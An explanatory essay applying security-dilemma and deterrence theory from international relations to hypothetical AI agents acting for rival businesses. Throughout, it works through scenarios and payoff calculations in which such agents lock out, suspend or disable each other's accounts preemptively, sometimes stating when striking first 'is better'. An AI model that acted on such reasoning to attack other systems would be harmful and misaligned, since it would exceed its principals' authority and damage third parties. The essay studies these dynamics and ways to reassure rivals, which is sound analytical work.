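# Security dilemmas and preemptive strike incentives among AI agents

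## What a security dilemma is and how AI agents could face one

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe, so that all can end up worse off even if none wants a fight. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain wars between states that did not want war. It applies wherever parties can hurt one another and no higher authority can stop them. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could end up in this position. If each agent acts for a different person or company and can damage the others' systems, each may have reason to attack merely because it expects to be attacked.

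Suppose Ada and Ben run competing businesses, and each has given an AI agent broad authority to pay bills, rent computing power, keep records and sign contracts. Ada and Ben are the *principals*, the people the agents act for. An agent that has this kind of authority and acts for one principal is a *delegate*. The two delegates work on many of the same platforms, and each can cut off the other's accounts, computing power or data. No higher authority can forbid such an attack or undo it in time. Political theorists call this condition *anarchy*, meaning that nobody can enforce rules on all parties, not that there is disorder. Real businesses can usually turn to courts and cloud providers, so the example covers only cases where such help is unavailable or comes too late.

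An attack here means any act that takes away another delegate's means of acting, such as revoking its passwords, freezing its accounts, using up its computing quota, or deleting its records. Defence is whatever keeps those means available, such as spare copies or a second provider. A delegate is defeated when it can no longer act for its principal, even if the program survives. Ada's delegate would be defeated if a perfect copy of it remained on a disk but had no money to spend and nothing to run on. A delegate that lost everything on Monday but was back at work on Tuesday would have suffered little. A delegate fears the other side, whether or not it feels anything, when it estimates a chance of attack high enough to change what it does.

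### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950). He described groups that live side by side with no higher unit over them. Each group worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape theirs. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep gathering power. Ada's delegate might start this cycle by acquiring administrator rights over a payment platform only so that no one can lock it out, because those rights would also let it lock out Ben's delegate.

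Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, reached much the same idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians long afterwards often find two parties, each half right, caught in a terrible predicament. His 1951 book *History and Human Relations* called the problem an "irreducible dilemma". Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, distinguish the two men's accounts by the source of the problem. Herz thought fear created a structure of conflict between groups, in which the basic choice was to kill or perish, whereas Butterfield thought people know their own intentions are peaceful and cannot grasp how those intentions look from the other side. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed,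 according to Wheeler (2008) in *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*.

This difference matters more for AI agents than it did for statesmen. Herz's circle requires only anarchy and the power to do harm, so it could arise among agents that have nothing like a human psychology. Butterfield's version depends on a failure to see how one looks to others, and experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents fail in this way.

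### Greed, accident and real conflicts of interest

Many attacks have nothing to do with a security dilemma. When choosing how to act, a *security-seeking* agent ranks peace above a successful attack, while a *greedy* agent ranks the successful attack higher. To tell the two apart, suppose that Ada's delegate became certain that Ben's would never attack. A security-seeking delegate would then have no reason to strike, but a greedy one still would, and striking would be safer than before.

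Other quarrels would survive the same test. If Ada and Ben both need the only block of computing time on sale before a deadline, they have a real conflict of interests, whatever their delegates believe about attacks. And if a bug in a clean-up script makes Ada's delegate delete Ben's records, that is an accident, since no belief about Ben entered into it. (An accident can still *start* a security dilemma, if Ben's delegate takes the deletion for an opening move.)

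Some of Butterfield's contemporaries suspected that he mistook something worse for tragic misunderstanding. A reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought that he carried Christian charity "almost to excess", given the power of bad men. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, held that discord lies in the nature of things. According to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), he would have expected little from better knowledge of an adversary's intentions. These are good objections to the claim that most wars are security dilemmas, but they do not show that security dilemmas never occur. Booth and Wheeler sensibly limit the dilemma to the stage when a government must still decide what another state's preparations mean and how to answer them. Once it has concluded that the other state is a definite threat, it faces a strategic challenge instead.

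### Three games

Game theory gives a precise way to distinguish fear from greed. Each delegate chooses to hold back or attack without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each delegate from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Ada's delegate first in each cell and Ben's second. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither delegate can do better by changing only its own choice.

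If both delegates are greedy, and each would rather trade blows than take one passively, they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben's delegate holds back | Ben's delegate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's delegate holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ada's delegate attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each delegate does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other attacks. When the delegates play once, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to attack and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

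Swapping the 4 and the 3, so that each delegate likes peace best, gives the assurance game. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Assurance game (stag hunt) | Ben's delegate holds back | Ben's delegate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's delegate holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
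| Ada's delegate attacks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Peace and mutual attack are now both equilibria. A delegate that broke the peace would lower its payoff from 4 to 3, and if only one delegate stopped fighting, its payoff would drop from 2 to 1.

The game of chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In this game, each delegate would like to exploit the other, but mutual attack is the worst outcome because it might wipe out records that both businesses need.

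| Chicken | Ben's delegate holds back | Ben's delegate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's delegate holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ada's delegate attacks | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here each equilibrium has one delegate attacking and the other giving way, so both have a motive to look reckless.

Two security-seeking delegates that fear each other are playing the assurance game. Their ranking of the outcomes follows almost from the definition of security-seeking. Each prefers peace most, then striking an unprepared rival, then mutual attack, and finally being struck while holding back. The dilemma depends on the order of the last two, because a security-seeking delegate that preferred being struck to mutual attack would hold back whatever it expected its rival to do.

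Although both delegates like peace best, either may attack if it doubts that the other will keep the peace. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that a hunter may abandon the stag because he thinks another hunter has misunderstood the situation, cannot control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party. Voicing such doubts makes things worse because it gives the others more reason to expect him to leave. How much doubt it takes to make a delegate attack depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which these rankings leave out.

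A party can also overlook the peaceful equilibrium. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build. A delegate that listed its options the same way would miss the best outcome in the table.

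Jervis names three difficulties that states face but the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt do not. First, a state that is content today may not be content later, just as Ben may give his delegate new instructions tomorrow. Second, a state may seek resources abroad only because nobody can guarantee its supplies, just as Ada's delegate might tie up computing power that Ben's also needs. The third is the security dilemma itself, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies. The security dilemma therefore describes how sensible precautions can push two peaceful parties towards the bad equilibrium in the table, which shows only the choice of whether to strike.

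An agent in a security dilemma may attack first because it believes the other side is about to attack (a *preemptive attack*) or because it expects the other side to become too strong later (a *preventive attack*).

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought that the harm a party would suffer if exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the stag hunt, a starving hunter will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. A party that can survive a first strike can wait to see what the other does, so it needs fewer of the preparations that alarm its neighbours. Whether an AI delegate could survive a first strike may depend largely on whether it has a backup.

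In Jervis's account, two conditions decide whether parties can be safe together. The first is whether attack is easier than defence. This covers how much a party must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which governs arms races, and whether it does better, with the forces it already has, to strike first or to absorb an attack, which governs crises. The second is whether anyone can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought nobody could, because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agreed that there is no clean definition but thought that many cases are clear enough, such as a fort, which cannot be moved into a neighbouring country.

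| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look the same | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be safe |
| Attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

The doubly dangerous world is easy to build in software. Suppose both delegates hold administrator rights on one platform. The rights that let Ada's delegate shut intruders out of its own account also let it suspend the account of Ben's delegate. Suspending an account takes one command, but recovering it takes three weeks. Ada's delegate cannot protect itself without gaining the power to disable Ben's delegate, and at a tense moment using that power looks like the safest course. Parties that only want to keep what they have will then behave like aggressors. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to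 this, although its leaders had misjudged the balance between attack and defense. They believed attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Delegates would also act on an estimate of the balance, and they could get it just as wrong.

The security dilemma is much milder when defence has the advantage, even if neither side can tell what the other intends. Suppose both delegates rent general-purpose servers, which can either flood a rival with traffic or absorb such a flood. If absorbing a flood takes a tenth as many servers as sending it, Ben's delegate can answer ten new servers with one, Ada's needs even less capacity to answer that one, and the race dies out. Jervis thought that roughly these conditions held in most periods of history.

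If both conditions are reversed, breaking in is far easier than keeping intruders out, but tools for attack are unmistakable. A shared log shows every tool that each delegate acquires, and a stolen password to Ben's account does nothing to guard Ada's. Peaceful delegates can recognise each other by what they decline to acquire, and any delegate that starts collecting passwords gives the others warning. Jervis finds no security dilemma here, although an aggressor could still win, and even a peaceful party may attack first if attack is easy enough. He expects warning because he assumes that offensive weapons almost always take a fair amount of time to procure and are hard to disguise. But copying a password takes a moment and may leave no trace, so software agents could move far more easily than armies into the doubly dangerous case, where attack has the advantage and cannot be told apart from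 defence.

In the doubly stable world, the delegates would protect themselves with offline copies and with account keys that only Ada or Ben can replace, in person. Suppose that these are cheap and defeat most attacks. They can't be used against anyone else's systems, so each delegate can have as many as it likes without alarming the other. Jervis believed that the European powers could have lived in such a world in the first decade of the twentieth century if they had understood their own technology.

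Even a backup can be threatening if the agent that holds it can also attack. Booth and Wheeler note that when people describe weapons as defensive, strategists reply that a shield is a great help to someone who also carries a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defences this way. If Ada's delegate can cut off Ben's and has complete backups of its own, the backups remove its main reason to fear retaliation. Jervis's best case is therefore a party that can survive being cheated but would still lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation broke down.

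## The spiral model and the deterrence model

In chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of why a threat may restrain one rival and provoke another. In the *spiral model*, conflict grows from mutual fear, so threats make it worse. In the *deterrence model*, conflict comes from aggressors who doubt the other side's resolve, so concessions make it worse.

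In both models, conflict results from a mistaken forecast of how the other side will react, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on the chapter. In a spiral, one party punishes another, expecting better behaviour in return. Suppose Ben's delegate copies some administrator passwords as a precaution. Ada's delegate suspends one of Ben's accounts for an hour as a warning. Ben's delegate now has evidence that a lockout is coming, so it takes control of a second platform. Ada's delegate concludes that its warning was too mild and suspends three accounts. The two may have had almost nothing to quarrel about at the start. Jervis later warned that leaders in the final stages of such a conflict may think war is inevitable and then see striking first as the only way to limit the damage.

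The deterrence model involves two mistakes. Suppose Ben's delegate is greedy and demands part of Ada's computing quota. Ada's delegate gives way, expecting the concession to satisfy Ben's delegate. Ben's delegate learns that threats work and demands more. When Ada's delegate finally refuses and threatens to retaliate, Ben's delegate takes the threat for a bluff and goes too far.

Firmness therefore works against a greedy rival and backfires against a frightened one, while concessions do the reverse. Some rivals respond well to either treatment, and some to neither. Deterrence can also fail when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely that harm is, as Jervis points out in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982). For example, a threat to close Ben's account will not deter his delegate if Ben was already about to cancel it.

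The MIT handout gives three explanations for why a party would fail to see that it is frightening its rival. People tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and they assume that the other side knows this, so they mistake its anger for malice. Patriotic schoolbooks leave out the injuries that a nation has done to others. And leaders often expect a threatened state to give in when it is more likely to resist. A delegate could make the first two mistakes without having a human psychology. Its logs record the reasons for its own actions, but it sees only what its rival did, not the reasons for it. If it shortens its old logs to save space and loses the record of the harm it did to Ben, his delegate's hostility will look unprovoked.

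### 1914 and the 1930s

The First World War is the standard example of a spiral. Germany built a battle fleet, Britain built more ships in response, and on the continent each country's war plans gave its neighbours a reason to mobilise quickly. On this reading, the powers exaggerated one another's hostility and went to war over differences they could have settled.

Many historians think Germany was simply aggressive. Fritz Fischer made the best-known case in *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. But Glaser (1992) points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that German expansionism does not by itself refute the spiral model, since a frightened state may also want to expand. A critic would have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war. Scholars also disagree about whether German fears were reasonable. Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder blame a "cult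 of the offensive", a misplaced faith in attack, while Scott Sagan argues that Germany had strong strategic reasons for its policies.

The standard example of the deterrence model comes from the 1930s. Britain and France let Hitler send troops into the Rhineland in 1936. At Munich in 1938 they let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, and the following March he occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but he invaded it anyway. According to the deterrence model, he discounted Britain's warning because of the earlier concessions.

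Few historians think that Hitler only wanted security, although A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), portrayed him as an opportunist who took what others offered. Historians disagree more about the British. Defenders of Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, argue that Britain was too weak to fight in 1938 and needed time to rearm. R. A. C. Parker argued in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) that Chamberlain had better options and rejected them. If his defenders are right, Chamberlain made the Munich agreement partly to buy time. That would fit the deterrence model less well, because the model assumes the appeaser expected its concessions to work.

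### How to find out which model applies

The MIT handout suggests asking whether the rival is an aggressor *and knows it*. An aggressor that knows what it is assumes that everyone else knows this too, so it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Some aggressors forget each attack as soon as it is over, and conciliation may be safer with them. The legitimacy of the rival's demand also matters, because giving in to an unfair demand sets a wider precedent. So does the rival's strength, because a strong rival is more likely to think that its threats won the concession. Finally, it matters whether the concession would help the rival take more. Ada's delegate can give up a delivery slot fairly safely, but giving up administrator rights would make the next demand harder to resist.

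Most of this is useful only once Ada's delegate has some idea of what Ben's delegate wants, which is hard to work out. Jervis advised asking what the adversary could do that would test one's view of it, in a passage that the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki (a set of study notes) quotes. If Ada's delegate thinks that Ben's is greedy, it should be able to name something that a greedy delegate would not do, because otherwise no evidence could change its mind.

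One clue to an agent's intentions is whether it has capabilities that a security-seeker would not need. Glaser distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs for its own safety from those that are optional, and argues that the optional kind is more likely to suggest bad intentions. A delegate reveals little by holding administrator rights that it needs to keep its own account running, but much more by acquiring the same rights on a platform it never uses. Even then, it may have an innocent reason, such as wanting something to trade away in negotiations.

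It also helps if both sides see the same evidence. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish mistrust (doubt about what kind of opponent one faces), misperception (error about what the opponent did) and misunderstanding (error about what the opponent saw one do). In their analysis, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. For example, if a failed login appears on a shared log, both delegates know that it needs explaining, but if only Ben's delegate sees it, Ada's may not know why Ben's has turned hostile.

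### Kydd's account of reassurance

Assurances alone prove little, because a greedy agent can give them too. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, recalls that the German emperor only worsened relations with Britain when he told a *Daily Telegraph* reporter that his navy was meant for use against Japan.

A *costly signal*, a gesture that a security-seeking agent is willing to make but a greedy agent would find too dangerous or too great a sacrifice, is better evidence. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risks for cooperation than untrustworthy parties are. The risk must be moderate, because an aggressor will copy a gesture that gives up nothing of military value, and nobody will make one that gives up too much.

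Suppose Ada's delegate asks a platform to withdraw its power to suspend other customers, and Ben's delegate can check that this has happened. Ben's delegate began with a probability of 0.5 that Ada's was security-seeking. It thinks that 80% of security-seekers would make this gesture but only 20% of greedy agents would. By Bayes' rule, the probability is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

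If Ada's delegate could have made the gesture and did not, the probability falls to 0.2. The result depends on how much more likely one type is to make the gesture than the other. If 80% of greedy agents would also make it, the probability stays at 0.5. If the probability starts at 0.1, the original gesture raises it only to about 0.31.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) addresses how large the gesture should be, using a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each party holds back or attacks in a first round with lower stakes, sees what the other did, and then chooses again. The payoffs are those given earlier for the assurance game (for a security-seeker) and the prisoner's dilemma (for a greedy agent), with 2 subtracted from each, so mutual attack is worth 0 and being struck while holding back is worth −1. First-round payoffs are multiplied by the size of the stakes.

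Suppose each delegate thinks the other has only a 0.25 chance of being security-seeking. With these payoffs, a security-seeker would hold back in a single round only if that chance were at least 0.5. The gesture here is holding back in the first round. The table gives each type's expected total over both rounds, assuming that its rival treats the gesture as proof of peaceful intent and that other security-seekers make the gesture while other greedy agents do not.

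| First-round stakes | Security-seeker makes gesture | Security-seeker attacks | Greedy agent makes gesture | Greedy agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

At stakes of 0.25, a greedy agent does better by making the gesture and then exploiting the other agent's trust, so the gesture doesn't show that an agent is a security-seeker. At 1.5, the gesture is too risky even for a security-seeker. At 0.75, only a security-seeker makes it, so two security-seekers can identify each other and keep the peace in the second round.

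With these payoffs, such a gesture is possible whenever the stakes are between 0.5 and 1. If trust falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. It never disappears completely, which is why Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that security-seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If so, spirals in which neither side is greedy should be rare. But a range that narrow would be easy to miss, especially for delegates that can only roughly guess each other's payoffs.

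Kydd's 1997 model also shows how suspicion can grow without anyone making a mistake. Each state gets a private, unreliable clue about the other, so some security-seekers are trusting and others fearful. Greedy states build up arms, and fearful security-seekers may too, so anyone who sees a build-up has good reason to be more afraid. If every greedy state and half of all security-seekers built arms, seeing a build-up would lower the probability that a state was security-seeking from a half to a third. Weak states and those that would be most harmed by arms races and war are the most likely to hold back from building arms to signal that they seek only security. Kydd adds that war between two security-seekers is a danger only if striking first gives an advantage.

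(Usage varies here. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, which would exclude Kydd's case.)

### Can anyone know another's intentions?

John Mearsheimer, the best-known *offensive realist*, thinks anarchy makes great powers compete whatever their preferences. He replies to optimists like Kydd that nobody can verify a state's intentions, and that intentions can change. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, agrees that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Four scholars, including Glaser and Kydd, published replies to Rosato.

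Offensive realists also doubt that a gesture of the right size is ever available. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". When parties are afraid, even peaceful ones find gestures too risky, and when they feel safe, aggressors make them too. Kydd's model shows that a gesture of the right size is logically possible, because a greedy agent that makes one always gives up a chance to exploit its rival, while a security-seeker doesn't. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory and found that gestures worked best at intermediate stakes, as it predicts. But peaceful players cooperated much less often than predicted, and low initial trust did more harm.

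Part of the trouble may be that people give more weight to signs of hostility than to signs of goodwill. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which members of the American public took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones. So the offensive realists may describe frightened people fairly well, even if they are wrong about what a rational party must do.

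Glaser objects that each of Jervis's models pairs one motive with one level of fear. The spiral model's adversary is insecure but not greedy, while the deterrence model's is greedy and secure, understands that its rival is peaceful, and takes concessions as a sign of weakness. But a state can be both greedy and insecure. Threats make such a state more desperate, and concessions may encourage it to seek more. The natural response is to defend oneself firmly by means that cannot be used for attack, such as the offline copies and account keys of Jervis's doubly stable world. Where that kind of defence works, it is probably the best policy for a delegate that can't tell which kind of adversary it faces.

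### What type means for an AI delegate

In Kydd's models, a party's *type* (whether it is security-seeking or greedy) stays the same throughout. But the conduct of Ada's delegate depends on Ada as well as on its instructions and how a developer trained the underlying model, and Ada can rewrite the instructions overnight or switch to another model. Ben's delegate needs to know whether Ada's delegate will prefer peace to a successful attack when it next has the chance to attack. Even if Ben's delegate could read the code of Ada's delegate, it would learn nothing about what Ada will decide tomorrow.

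A gesture may be evidence about only the delegate or only its principal. If the delegate gives up administrator rights on its own initiative, that is evidence about its training and present instructions, and it no longer counts once Ada replaces both. If Ada stakes her own money, that is evidence about Ada, and it still counts after she changes the model. If the principal is a company, its internal politics matter too. Glaser argues that one state's military policy can shift the balance of power between factions inside another. A threat from Ada's delegate might likewise strengthen the people at Ben's company who want a more aggressive delegate.

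An actor's conduct can change as it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same. One argument in an exchange of letters about China's intentions (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) is that Beijing's tolerance for risk has risen with its power, even if its goals have not changed. A delegate's good behavior with a small budget may therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave with a large one.

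In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask which reassurances between states could still work after a great increase in power. They consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack preemptively. The table applies Patell and Guest's four kinds of cost to Ada and Ben.

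| Kind of cost | When Ada pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever she does later | A costly public audit |
| Installment | Later, whatever she does | A monthly fee to an inspector |
| Tying hands | Only if her delegate attacks | Losing customers after breaking a public promise |
| Reducible | Now, but she recovers it if her delegate holds back | A deposit with a third party |

Sunk costs fail to show that Ada is peaceful because she would accept a larger one if she were greedy. Suppose that Ada would lose *c* if Ben's delegate attacked early, and that her own delegate could later gain *V* by attacking. A greedy Ada would accept a sunk cost of up to *V* + *c* to avoid the early attack and get her chance. A peaceful Ada, who gains nothing from attacking, would accept only up to *c*. Any sunk cost large enough to deter a greedy Ada would therefore also deter a peaceful one.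 Installment costs fail for much the same reason. Kydd's gesture avoids this problem because a greedy agent that makes it gives up a chance to attack now, whereas Patell and Guest consider a party that can wait until it is stronger.

Penalties that fall only on an attacker are more promising. If Ada would lose at least *V* by breaking the peace, even a greedy Ada does better by keeping it. In Patell and Guest's basic model, both types then accept the penalty, so Ben's delegate doesn't learn which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Making the penalty large enough is difficult, however, and if Ada puts down a deposit, she might wait to attack until she gets it back, or take it by force. For states, Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in another country's jurisdiction, where their owner could use them remotely but would risk losing them by attacking. Ada could similarly run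 part of her business on servers that a third company would shut down if her delegate attacked.

Rules built into an AI system give rivals limited reassurance. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for sovereignty into a *model specification*, the document describing how a developer intends a system to behave. But training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, and anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply undo much of its safety training. A rival would need proof that nobody has altered the system since training and that no unrestricted system is running elsewhere.

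Mearsheimer's objection that intentions can change therefore applies more strongly to delegates than to states. But a delegate need not assume the worst. Patell and Guest show that if a peaceful party may turn aggressive with probability *p*, its rival should attack only if *p* is greater than what the rival would lose by attacking divided by what it would lose by being exploited. Suppose the gesture has raised the probability that Ada's delegate is security-seeking to 0.8, but there is a 10% chance that Ada will change its instructions and make it greedy. The chance that it stays peaceful is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves a 0.28 chance of exploitation. If Ben's delegate would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being disabled, the threshold is 0.1, and it attacks despite the gesture. If a backup cut the loss from being disabled to 30, the threshold would rise to a third, and Ben's delegate would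 hold back even though the chance of exploitation was still 0.28.

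## When one attack can disable the other side

In the last example, a backup changed what Ben's delegate should do even though its estimate of Ada's intentions stayed the same. Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, worked out why what a single attack can do matters so much. His argument first appeared in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper, and became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960).

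Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks *he* wants to shoot, and so on. Either man could shoot in self-defence, even though the other would have shot only for the same reason. Business partners who could each run off with the firm's money face the same problem, as do gang members who could inform on each other.

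### How much fear it takes

Four payoffs decide whether a delegate should strike. P is its payoff from peace, F from striking a rival that holds back, W from a fight in which both strike, and S from holding back while the rival strikes. Suppose Ada's delegate thinks that Ben's will strike with probability *q*. If it holds back, it can expect (1 − q)P + qS. If it strikes, it can expect (1 − q)F + qW. Striking is better when

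q(W − S) > (1 − q)(P − F),

which is the same as

q > (P − F) / ((P − F) + (W − S)).

P − F is what a delegate loses by striking a rival that would have kept the peace, and W − S is what it loses by waiting when the rival was about to strike. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more likely an attack can seem before the delegate does better by striking first.

| Situation | P | F | W | S | Strike if q is above |
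|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Backups soften the blow | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Striking costs almost nothing | 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.14 |

The delegate prefers peace to every other outcome in all three rows, but in the last row it should attack if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will.

### Whether fear of fear adds anything

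Schelling suspected that a small temptation to attack would grow as each side took into account the other's fear, and then the fear that its own fear caused in the other. He found it surprisingly hard to show this happening between rational players. He first gave each step its own probability (the other side wants to attack, it thinks I want to attack, it thinks I think it wants to attack). But nothing connected the steps, so each probability had to be guessed separately.

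He then gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, by accident, or because its real payoffs differ from the ones in the table. Both players know both chances. Under these assumptions, a player's fear that the other will strike out of fear either adds nothing to the chance of attack or makes war certain. If the chance is 0.1 for each delegate and the threshold is 0.40, as in the starting case, both delegates know that neither has enough reason to strike, so the chance of attack stays at 0.1. If the chance for Ben's delegate were 0.45, Ada's would strike, and Ben's would know this and strike too.

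Schelling got the same result when the players moved in turn, although small chances of attack then accumulate. A 1% chance of a mistaken attack each day becomes about a 26% chance of at least one over thirty days, so a long standoff can be dangerous even when the daily risk is small.

Schelling also noticed that a party can gain by losing the power to surprise its rival. Suppose Ben's delegate has a 0.6 chance of attacking by mistake. In the starting case, Ada's delegate would strike first, Ben's would expect this, and both would end up with 3. If Ben's delegate had an alarm that made any attack on the delegate an even fight, F for Ada's delegate would fall from 8 to 3. Its threshold would rise to 0.70, so it would hold back. Its expected payoff would then be 4, and Ben's delegate would do better too. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared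 vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, it might make sense for Ada to pay for Ben's alarm.

Schelling's models produced a real spiral only when fear made a mistaken attack more likely, for example by making a party more willing to act on an uncertain warning.

### When nobody knows who is aggressive

Schelling's all-or-nothing result depends on each player knowing how dangerous the other is. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop that assumption and find the spiral he was looking for. In their model, two players simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of acquiring them but not the other's. Nearly all players rank the outcomes as in the assurance game.

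Suppose two delegates are deciding whether to acquire administrator rights that could lock the other out. The cost to each, in money and trouble, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Being the only one with the rights is worth 0.2, and being the only one without them means losing 20. The 2% of delegates whose cost is below 0.2 will acquire the rights whatever they expect the other to do. A delegate with a slightly higher cost would rather abstain, but a 2% chance of losing 20 is enough to change its mind. That raises the share acquiring the rights to about 6%, which changes more minds, and the share climbs to 14%, 29%, 60% and then 100%. Each delegate can work through these steps in advance, so the process takes no time. The only equilibrium is for both to acquire the rights, although 98% of delegates would most prefer that neither did.

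At every step, the chain needs enough low-cost delegates to make the next group want the rights too. This requires *d* × G(*c*) to be at least *c* at every cost, where *d* is the loss from being the only one without the rights and G(*c*) is the share of delegates whose cost is at most *c*. Here *d* × G(*c*) is 20 × *c*/10, or twice *c*, so the condition holds. If all but the aggressive 2% had costs of 5 or more, the chain would stop at 2%, because even a delegate with a cost of 5 would want the rights only if it saw more than a 24% chance that its rival would get them. The chain also fails if everyone can see one side's cost and that cost is not very low. In principle, it might therefore be enough for Ada alone to open her delegate to inspection to stop the chain.

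Nonbinding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, which economists call *cheap talk*, can undo most of the damage. This is surprising because every player wants its rival unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive players and ordinary players both claim to be doves, while those in between call themselves hawks. These intermediate players would arm against an armed rival and refrain against an unarmed one, so they care most about knowing what the rival will do, and announcing that they are hawks removes that uncertainty.

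| | Very tough (says "dove") | Fairly tough (says "hawk") | Ordinary (says "dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough player arms |
| **Fairly tough** | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Ordinary** | Only the very tough player arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

Without cheap talk, fear spreads from the few aggressors through the fairly tough players to everyone else. Once the fairly tough players have identified themselves, two ordinary players who both say "dove" can risk trusting each other, provided that aggressors are rare. The chance of an arms race then falls from certainty to almost nothing. An ordinary player still occasionally trusts an aggressor and suffers for it, and Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk can't prevent an arms race without this risk.

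Cheap talk works only if both players expect it to, because ignoring all messages is also an equilibrium. The result also does not carry over to starting a war when the perceived advantage of moving first is large, because talk cannot restrain a player that would strike even a peaceful rival. Cheap talk may therefore do more to stop delegates from collecting dangerous permissions than to restrain them once they have those permissions and can disable a rival with one command.

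### Weapons that deter and weapons that invite attack

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) study two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. P is now the value of indefinite peace. If both groups know all the payoffs, peace can last whenever P is at least as large as F. How much a surprise attack would hurt its victim makes no difference, because neither group expects one.

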